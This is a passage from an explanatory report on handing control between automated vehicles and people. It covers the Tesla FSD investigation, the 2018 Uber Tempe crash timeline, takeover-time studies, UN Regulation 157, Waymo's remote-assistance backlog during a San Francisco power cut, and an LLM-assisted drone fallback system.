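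*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), which covers a separate investigation into traffic violations, summarises Tesla's general defence that it has repeatedly told drivers that the cars can't drive themselves and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. That argument bears on who is responsible for a crash, but it is a weaker answer to a question about warnings, because a driver who is ready to intervene still needs some sign that the cameras can no longer see properly, particularly if the road looks clear through the windscreen.

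The last filing that seems to be public dates from August 2026. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. It asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the agency extended their deadline to 23 September (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The eight include the radar documents, the crash data, the list of driver alerts and the changes made to reduce false detections. The requests about the alert's colour and the counts of correct and false warnings kept the August deadline. No answers appear to be public.

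As of December 2026, NHTSA appears to have neither ordered a recall nor closed the case, which Digital Trends still described as open in October. The agency has raised concerns about the monitor but has not found a defect. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could last until about September 2027. Teslarati (2026) notes that this stage does not guarantee a recall.

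Tesla has kept changing FSD during the investigation, and in November it began releasing version 15 to a group of early users. The release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list improved speed handling in bad weather and less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles. If the new speed handling makes cars slow down in fog, drivers will have more time to respond to an alert, but the looser monitoring makes them more likely to be looking elsewhere when it appears.

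## The Uber crash and takeover rules: how fast a person can take control

NHTSA's finding that Tesla's alerts came late or not at all leaves open how much warning a driver needs. One unusually well-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit street at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline in fractions of a second in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

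The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, 11 cameras, eight radars and a lidar. It drove itself along mapped routes, and one employee, the operator, had the job of watching the road and taking over if needed. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Nearly all the labels in the timeline came from the lidar, so the crash is evidence about perception in general more than about vision models.

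### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | New object again |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | Several changes of label |
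| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | New object again |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

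The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels did so much harm because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. As a result, it processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

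### A second without braking or an alert

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. When it detected one, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

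When the one-second delay ended, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes, partly because Uber's radars and Volvo's interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 versions that varied how the woman walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

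The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

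### Could the changing labels have triggered a handover?

A handover works only if

detection + alert + human response + manoeuvre < time before harm

In Tempe, the software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to recognise the danger, then suppressed its response for another second. But its labels for the pedestrian had started changing much earlier. A runtime monitor could have treated those changes as a sign of unreliable perception and alerted the operator before the software predicted a collision.

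To test this idea, we need to know the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. The NTSB puts it at about two seconds before impact, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. This estimate is cautious because a braking car also takes longer to reach the same spot. Stopping from that speed at full braking takes about 21 metres, and the car was still that far away 1.1 seconds before impact. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the real limit was probably between 1.1 and two seconds before impact.

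| Possible trigger | Seconds before impact | Left for alert and response, cautious limit | Left for alert and response, optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change of label | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Second change | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Label begins switching back and forth | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Change to bicycle | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Software recognises an emergency | 1.2 | None | 0.1 |
| Actual alert | 0.2 | None | None |

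The one measurement of how quickly this operator responded to an alert comes from about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging and she took control three seconds later. With the same response time, an alert at the first change of label would have given her just enough time to stop. An alert at the second would have been enough only on the optimistic limit. If the monitor had waited until the label was switching back and forth, she would have started braking about 0.8 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop, but full braking from then on could have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 35 km/h.

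A single change of label is the only trigger that is clearly sufficient, but it is also the least practical. It is weak evidence of danger, because objects often look different as a car gets closer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software tracks 300 objects on each trip around the route and changes the label of one in 50. The operator would get six alerts per trip. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, which would have meant about 300,000 alerts, nearly all false. An operator who had heard even a few hundred false alerts would probably take longer than three seconds to respond to a real one.

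A camera-only car might have had even less warning. The woman becomes visible in the driving system's forward camera recording only about two seconds before impact. But when police repeated the scene at night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

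Uber later addressed the cause directly by revising its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

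### First reaction, attention and steady control

Published takeover times range from under a second to 40 seconds, largely because researchers end the measurement at different points. The most common measure is the time from the takeover request, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 groups and test conditions, the average time to brake, steer or press a button was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

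This range partly reflects how much time people had. In one of the fastest experiments, participants braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, participants had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. Within single studies, giving people more time added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time. Takeover times therefore depend on people's willingness to hurry as well as their ability, so a driver who responds slowly to a relaxed request may respond faster in an emergency.

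Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over, so the measured times may be too short for a real driver whose first emergency handover comes after months without one. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where participants knew that something was likely to happen.

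*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individual takeover times could be much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are the outliers. If a car allowed every driver 2.72 seconds, many would not take control in time. The paper adds that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-emergency handovers. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car would travel about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 during the slowest. People reading a newspaper took longer than those monitoring the car, and their times varied more.

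The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had plenty of practice. Drivers who had been reading for an hour might do worse, though they might also hurry more if they could see a hazard. Stanton advised designers to allow for the full range of response times, not just the average. But with 26 people in the study, we can't infer much from the slowest time about how long the slowest one in a thousand drivers would take.

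In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. After the driver took over, the researchers measured eye movements, lane position and steering in five-second blocks.

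For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many, and their position in the lane became less steady. Both measures settled after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the handover. But the unexpected handovers happened only when drivers were inattentive, so inattention may explain the difference just as well as surprise does.

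A driver may be able to brake for a sudden obstacle in less than 40 seconds, since braking is much simpler than settling into a lane. Nobody in this part of the experiment faced such an obstacle. The table shows how the three sets of results relate.

| Study | Situation | What the clock measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 129 studies, from urgent to relaxed | Request or hazard to first action | 2.72 seconds on average |
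| Eriksson and Stanton | Motorway driving with no emergency | Request to resumed control | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Merat and colleagues | Automation switches off on a motorway | Switch-off to steady steering and lane position | 35 to 40 seconds |

A driver can respond quickly to a handover signal and still drive poorly. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes an experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the signal immediately but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness (knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, found that trust, fatigue and alcohol affected how well people drove after taking over, but did not list them among the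 main influences on takeover time. Measuring only the first action could therefore miss all three effects.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads for long periods without input from the driver. Unlike Uber's operator, the driver doesn't have to watch the road all the time but must respond when the car signals a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over.

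The original version of UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, allowed lane changes and added provisions on the manoeuvre that follows if the driver does not respond. The amendment was adopted in June 2022 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022)) and took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the title page of *UN Regulation No. 157*, published by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE).

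When the car issues a transition demand, it must also shut off any built-in display the driver has been using for something other than driving, according to a UNECE explanatory note. This removes a distraction and signals that something has changed. The requirement wouldn't have affected the Uber operator's own phone.

If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, a fallback that typically slows it to a stop. The car is usually said to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the takeover request begins, unless a severe fault forces it to act sooner. The driver may still not be ready when that time is up.

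Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. It is adequate according to one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, and according to another, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. But at least one of Eriksson and Stanton's participants took more than 25 seconds, and Merat's drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Some people would still be reading when the ten seconds ran out, and others would have taken over but not yet be driving well.

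Giving the driver more time to take over would require the car to anticipate trouble further ahead. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. In forty seconds at the higher speed, it travels more than 1.4 kilometres. The car can find a motorway exit at that distance on a map, but no camera would let it predict that a pedestrian will step out there.

For this reason the car has to handle sudden hazards itself. The regulation, as published on the legal database Lexploria, requires it to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, equal to its speed multiplied by a set time gap. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must restore that distance without braking harshly, unless it needs to make an emergency manoeuvre. This approach depends on the car still perceiving its surroundings well enough to drive for ten more seconds. If fog blocks the cameras'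 view, the car may not be able to keep driving for the time it has given the driver to take over.

As of 2026, the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties bound by Regulation 157. Britain's approval authority still uses the regulation for automated lane keeping systems, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May. A separate UN regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which it treats as partial automation (text on EUR-Lex). Drivers using those systems have to supervise throughout, as Uber's operator had to, so a ten-second request would not remove the need to watch the road.

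### Why rare handovers are harder

Uber's operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the car driving itself. On an earlier pass on the evening of the crash, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. Each uneventful trip gives a supervisor more reason to think that watching is unnecessary.

The NTSB calls the result automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. It cites experiments and accident studies in industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In Rovira's battlefield simulation, wrong advice likewise did more harm when the aid was usually right. The NTSB concludes that operators become more likely to miss a failure as automation improves.

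Watching television at work was against Uber's rules. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the cabin videos infrequently. This suggests that the job itself was a problem, as well as one employee's misconduct.

Even a conscientious driver can lose situation awareness, which is a separate problem from over-trust. Someone who trusts the car very little may still be looking at the wrong part of the road when the alert sounds, because the car has been choosing the speed and lane. Over-trust makes this worse by giving the driver a reason to look away, but a driver with no phone to look at is still not controlling the car.

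Better automation seems to make the remaining handovers harder, but the car can still be safer overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that one car needs its supervisor to take over every 1,000 kilometres and the supervisor fails one time in ten, so the car crashes every 10,000 kilometres. A much better car needs a takeover only every 100,000 kilometres, but its bored supervisor fails six times in ten, so it crashes about every 167,000 kilometres. The second car is far safer, even though its supervisor prevents only 40 per cent of potential crashes instead of 90. An engineer who assumed that the supervisor would still prevent 90 per cent would expect a crash every million kilometres, overestimating the distance between crashes by a factor of six.

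### Earlier warnings, driver monitoring and narrower requests

The usual reply is that designers can offset these problems by warning drivers earlier, monitoring them and asking less of them. Some evidence supports earlier and clearer warnings. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when they received a request than when they had to notice the problem themselves. They were 1.41 seconds faster with sound or vibration than with a purely visual request, though few studies tested this. That difference is an argument against silent messages such as Tesla's yellow one.

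A car could also warn the driver that it is uncertain before it needs to hand over control. Merat (2017) describes an experiment to test whether such an "uncertainty alert" keeps drivers more aware of their surroundings. A false alert would be less disruptive than an unnecessary takeover because it requires only the driver's attention. But the problem of the 300,000 false alerts would remain if the software sent one at every change of label.

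Driver monitoring is more likely to fix the underlying problem, but its effect depends heavily on the threshold. In the Tempe crash, the ten-second limit from the Leeds experiment would not have triggered a warning in the final three minutes, because the operator's longest glance down lasted 6.9 seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered seven warnings in that time. The last would have sounded about three seconds before impact, too late to be much use, so most of the benefit would have had to come from the earlier warnings changing her behaviour.

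About half the Leeds drivers learned to keep their eyes on the road by the third time the automation switched off. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a manager when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also brought back the second person in the car, a position it had removed about five months before the crash. But gaze is easier to measure than attention, and a bored driver can stare straight ahead without taking much in.

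The two sources of information would work better together: a monitor could sound an alert only if the labels were unstable and the operator was looking down. For an operator who looks down a third of the time, this would remove about two thirds of the alerts and keep the ones the operator needs, assuming that unstable labels are no more common when the operator is looking down. In Tempe, both conditions held from the first change of label, 5.2 seconds before impact.

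Narrower requests, such as the rescue drone's, are harder to use at 70 km/h. A question such as "Is that a person?" takes time to read, and the driver still has to look at the road before answering. The meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether narrower requests would save time. Average takeover times were longest, at 3.43 seconds, when drivers only had to steady the car on a straight road, compared with 2.66 seconds when they had to choose between braking and steering, probably because the more complicated situations were usually more urgent.

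Asking less of the operator is more practical if the car slows down first. If Uber's car had started braking at 3 metres per second squared, less than half the software's limit, when the label began switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have slowed to walking pace or stopped by the point of impact, even if the operator had never looked up. Needless braking carries a risk of rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its self-driving test cars before Tempe, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But a gentle slowdown gives the driver behind more time to react than an emergency stop does, and the car can cancel it as soon as the operator confirms that the road is clear.

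## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: when many vehicles ask at once

Uber's operator sat in the car and watched only that car. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so a car that needs a person's judgement must send a request to a remote worker who also serves many other cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests that the remote workers fell behind, and cars stood in traffic waiting for replies.

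### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person answers a question from the car or suggests what to do, while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This differs from remote driving, in which a person operates the car from a distance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes remote assistance at Waymo, where a car that is unsure how to proceed contacts the remote team, receives advice and typically drives on.

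Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies. Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but have done so only in training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*).

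Network delay matters much more in remote driving than in answering a car's request, because every steering correction arrives late. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A quarter of a second makes little difference to a car waiting at a junction for a "yes", but the car may have to wait far longer for someone to be free to answer.

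In Basich and colleagues' terms, a car that needs this confirmation is at the verified level for one manoeuvre. If no answer comes, the car stays where it is, which may protect it and its passengers but can block everyone behind it.

### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. There seems to be no official count of the traffic signals that failed, but eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars passed "more than 7,000 dark signals". That figure must count every time a car passed a dark signal, including when many cars passed the same one.

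Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The caution is reasonable because a camera may not be able to tell a signal without power from a working one whose light it has failed to detect, and a car that treated a working red light as a four-way stop could drive into cross traffic.

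The timeline below combines two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. One is from Waymo (2026) and the other is from the city's transport agency, SFMTA (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
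| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
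| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but The Voice of San Francisco points out that some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

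In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two more that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four.

SFMTA identified 42 robotaxi incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy, but warns that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

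Waymo has not made public how long the cars waited for replies. Its filing describes response times only as "longer than typical", and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. The 53-minute wait often mentioned in news reports was for an emergency dispatcher's call to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which is a separate queue from the cars' requests.

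Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is largely fair, since the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to. But if the design let a car wait in a traffic lane without a firm time limit, that was a software problem as much as a management one.

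### Why a quiet day is a poor guide to staffing

The number of people a fleet keeps busy is

people busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

If 1,000 vehicles each send one request every five hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the requests occupy 1.7 people on average. If the requests are independent, more than seven will be in progress at once only about 1/3,000 of the time, so a company with seven people on duty would seem to have more than enough staff.

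Then the signals fail, and each car sends six requests an hour. The same fleet now sends 6,000 requests an hour, which would take 50 people to answer. Twenty people can answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at about 600, when the 400 cars still moving send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them. Each car then drives for ten minutes on average between requests and waits 15 minutes for a reply.

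The calculation for the quiet day fails here because it treats requests as independent, whereas a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, much as snow affects every rescue drone over the same river. Long-run averages barely reflect this danger, since one six-hour outage a year would raise a car's yearly average only from 0.200 to 0.204 requests an hour.

In research on robot teams, fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise. In its simplest form, it is the time a robot can work without attention divided by the time each interaction takes, plus one. In the example, fan-out is 601 cars per person on a normal day and 21 during the outage, so it isn't safe to plan staffing for bad conditions using a fan-out measured in good ones. Later versions of the measure also count the time robots spend waiting for attention, which matters a great deal here.

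These invented figures can't fully explain what happened to Waymo. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, 70 agents could have answered them with 50 minutes of work each. The actual requests must have been more concentrated, more numerous or slower to answer, or fewer agents were available. The agents also serve Waymo's other cities, and the number on duty on the night of the power cut is not public.

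### Ways to shorten the queue, and their risks

The table applies three changes to the example with 1,000 cars, six requests an hour and 20 people.

| Change | Cars waiting at once | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many people | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 200 | 5 minutes |
| One message to the fleet removes four requests in five | About 10 | 30 seconds |

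Adding remote staff would shorten the queue without removing any checks. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it could not give a number. Staff who rarely do the job, or who are hurrying to clear hundreds of requests, may approve manoeuvres without looking properly.

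**Ranking by urgency.** According to SFCTA, Waymo has also created a kind of triage system. Ranking still leaves 600 cars waiting in the example, but a car in front of a fire engine can get help before one in a quiet side street. A low-ranked car waits longer, whereas a low-ranked drone in DroneResponse acts on its own judgement. If the software hasn't detected the fire engine, the most urgent request may be near the bottom of the list.

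If staff rank cars one by one, they can also miss how the cars obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A car at the back can't move until the one in front has moved, even if staff approve it first, so they may need to clear a whole street in the right order.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information and reduces their requests for remote assistance. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals. This change addresses the shared cause of the requests and has by far the largest effect of the changes in the table.

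Giving every car in a region the same answer also means that one mistake affects them all. If people answer 1,000 requests separately and are wrong 1 per cent of the time, about ten answers are wrong, probably at different junctions. If one answer with the same error rate covers all 1,000 cars, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong for all of them. The answer may also not fit every junction in the region. During the power cut, city staff ran signals from generators at several junctions, and parking control officers directed traffic at others (SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025)). A car still has to recognise a working signal or an officer's hand gesture inside a region marked as dark.

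The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this, because NTSB investigators found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A whole fleet could follow wrong advice in the same way.

Waymo wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", asking remote workers for confirmation less often. This removes a check that may sometimes have prevented a mistake. If remote workers would have refused one request in 200, then at 6,000 requests an hour, dropping the check would allow 30 bad decisions an hour, though few of them would lead to a crash. The gain is large if the workers nearly always said yes anyway. Waymo presumably knows how often they refused, but that figure is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was safe.

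**Stopping out of the way.** A car could limit how long it waits for remote staff, then turn onto another street or pull over if no one answers. Markey's office found that several companies already design their cars to do something similar when they can't reach remote staff in time. On the night of the power cut, Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park. Pulling over is also risky, because a car that is unsure of a junction has to change lanes using the same perception, and there may be no free space at the kerb. Deciding before the car enters the junction is safest, because a car that stops in the middle blocks several directions at once.

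The timing of these measures also matters. In the example, the queue is almost at its full length after half an hour. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after requests began to climb, and it let trips in progress continue so that riders could reach their destinations. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This alert acts as a runtime monitor for the whole fleet and can detect a shared problem that would look like ordinary caution in any single car.

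### What the companies have disclosed

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote workers help their cars, which is one of the three numbers needed to calculate how many remote workers a fleet needs. Waymo has published how many agents it has on duty, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts its fleet at some 3,000 robotaxis, so there are about 43 cars per agent. Without the request rate and the time each answer takes, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it has enough agents.

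The companies were more open about network delay, though Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. May Mobility reported a one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety concern, but its report has no figures for how long requests wait before someone answers.

Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, which San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood criticised at the March hearing. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. The known delays suggest he is right about speed, since a tenth of a second hardly affects a wait of several minutes, but they don't show whether someone abroad can judge a San Francisco junction as well as a local driver.

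From 1 July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi operators to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, KQED reports. The limit would apply to calls like the one on which a dispatcher waited 53 minutes, but not to the time a car waits for permission to cross. A company could meet the limit by moving staff from the cars' queue to the phones, but this would leave more cars stopped in the road and could lead to more calls from first responders.

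San Francisco has asked the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut because it could damage roads and communications as well as traffic signals, so a single message telling every car to treat dark signals as four-way stops would not be enough.

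## Drones that fall back safely without waiting for a person

If an earthquake brought down a city's phone network, its robotaxis could not ask a person for help. Drones can be without help even on an ordinary day, because they may fly out of radio range or move so fast that they reach an obstacle before a supervisor has looked at the screen. They therefore need a fallback that they can choose and carry out alone.

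*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that leaves the difficult judgement to a large language model instead of a person. The model can infer that a drone shouldn't land on a burning roof, even if nobody wrote a rule about fires. But it takes seconds to answer, so AESOP has to keep the drone safe in the meantime.

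### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

AESOP's fast monitor checks whether the scene is unusual. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, such as "a soccer ball on the ground". A small language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with stored ones from normal flights and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are too different.

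An unusual scene may be harmless, so the alarm starts a slower check. A larger language model receives the description and a list of available fallback locations, then reasons in writing about whether the object matters. It directs the drone either to carry on or to go to one of those locations. In one test, a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. The language model classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

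The planner keeps the fallbacks within reach while the language model decides. During normal flight, it calculates a path to the destination along with recovery paths to places where the drone can stay safely. The drone takes a step only if at least one recovery path will remain open afterwards. When the alarm sounds, it starts along a stretch that all the available recovery paths share, which is long enough to last through the language model's expected delay. If one landing site is on the left and another on the right, the drone doesn't commit to either until the answer arrives, so it usually slows down.

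Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen place within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a recovery path exists at the start, that the planner predicts the drone's motion correctly, and that the language model's answer arrives within the expected delay. It doesn't cover whether the model chooses the right place.

### How far the drone travels while it waits

Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, waits two seconds for a judgement at full speed, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

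distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 + 10 = 30 metres

The camera therefore has to show the hazard from at least 30 metres away. If the drone slows at 2 metres per second squared while it waits, it needs only about 20 metres. If it brakes fully as soon as the alarm sounds, it needs 10, but then every false alarm brings it to a halt.

The language models that Sinha and colleagues used took longer than two seconds on average. With step-by-step reasoning over an internet connection, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9. For flights with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the planner allowed 4.3 seconds, and 95 per cent of 500 trial queries finished within that time. The table applies the formula to these delays.

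| Delay before the judgement | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.1 m | 30 m | 80 m |
| 3.1 seconds (GPT-3.5 Turbo, average) | 3.2 m | 41 m | 102 m |
| 4.3 seconds (the planner's limit) | 4.4 m | 53 m | 126 m |
| 18.9 seconds (GPT-4, average) | 19 m | 199 m | 418 m |

The real drone flew at less than 1 metre per second, so its experiments fall in the first column of distances. A delivery drone at 20 metres per second would need to recognise an unusual object from more than 100 metres away, which is much harder for a camera.

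### Perfect recoveries and imperfect choices

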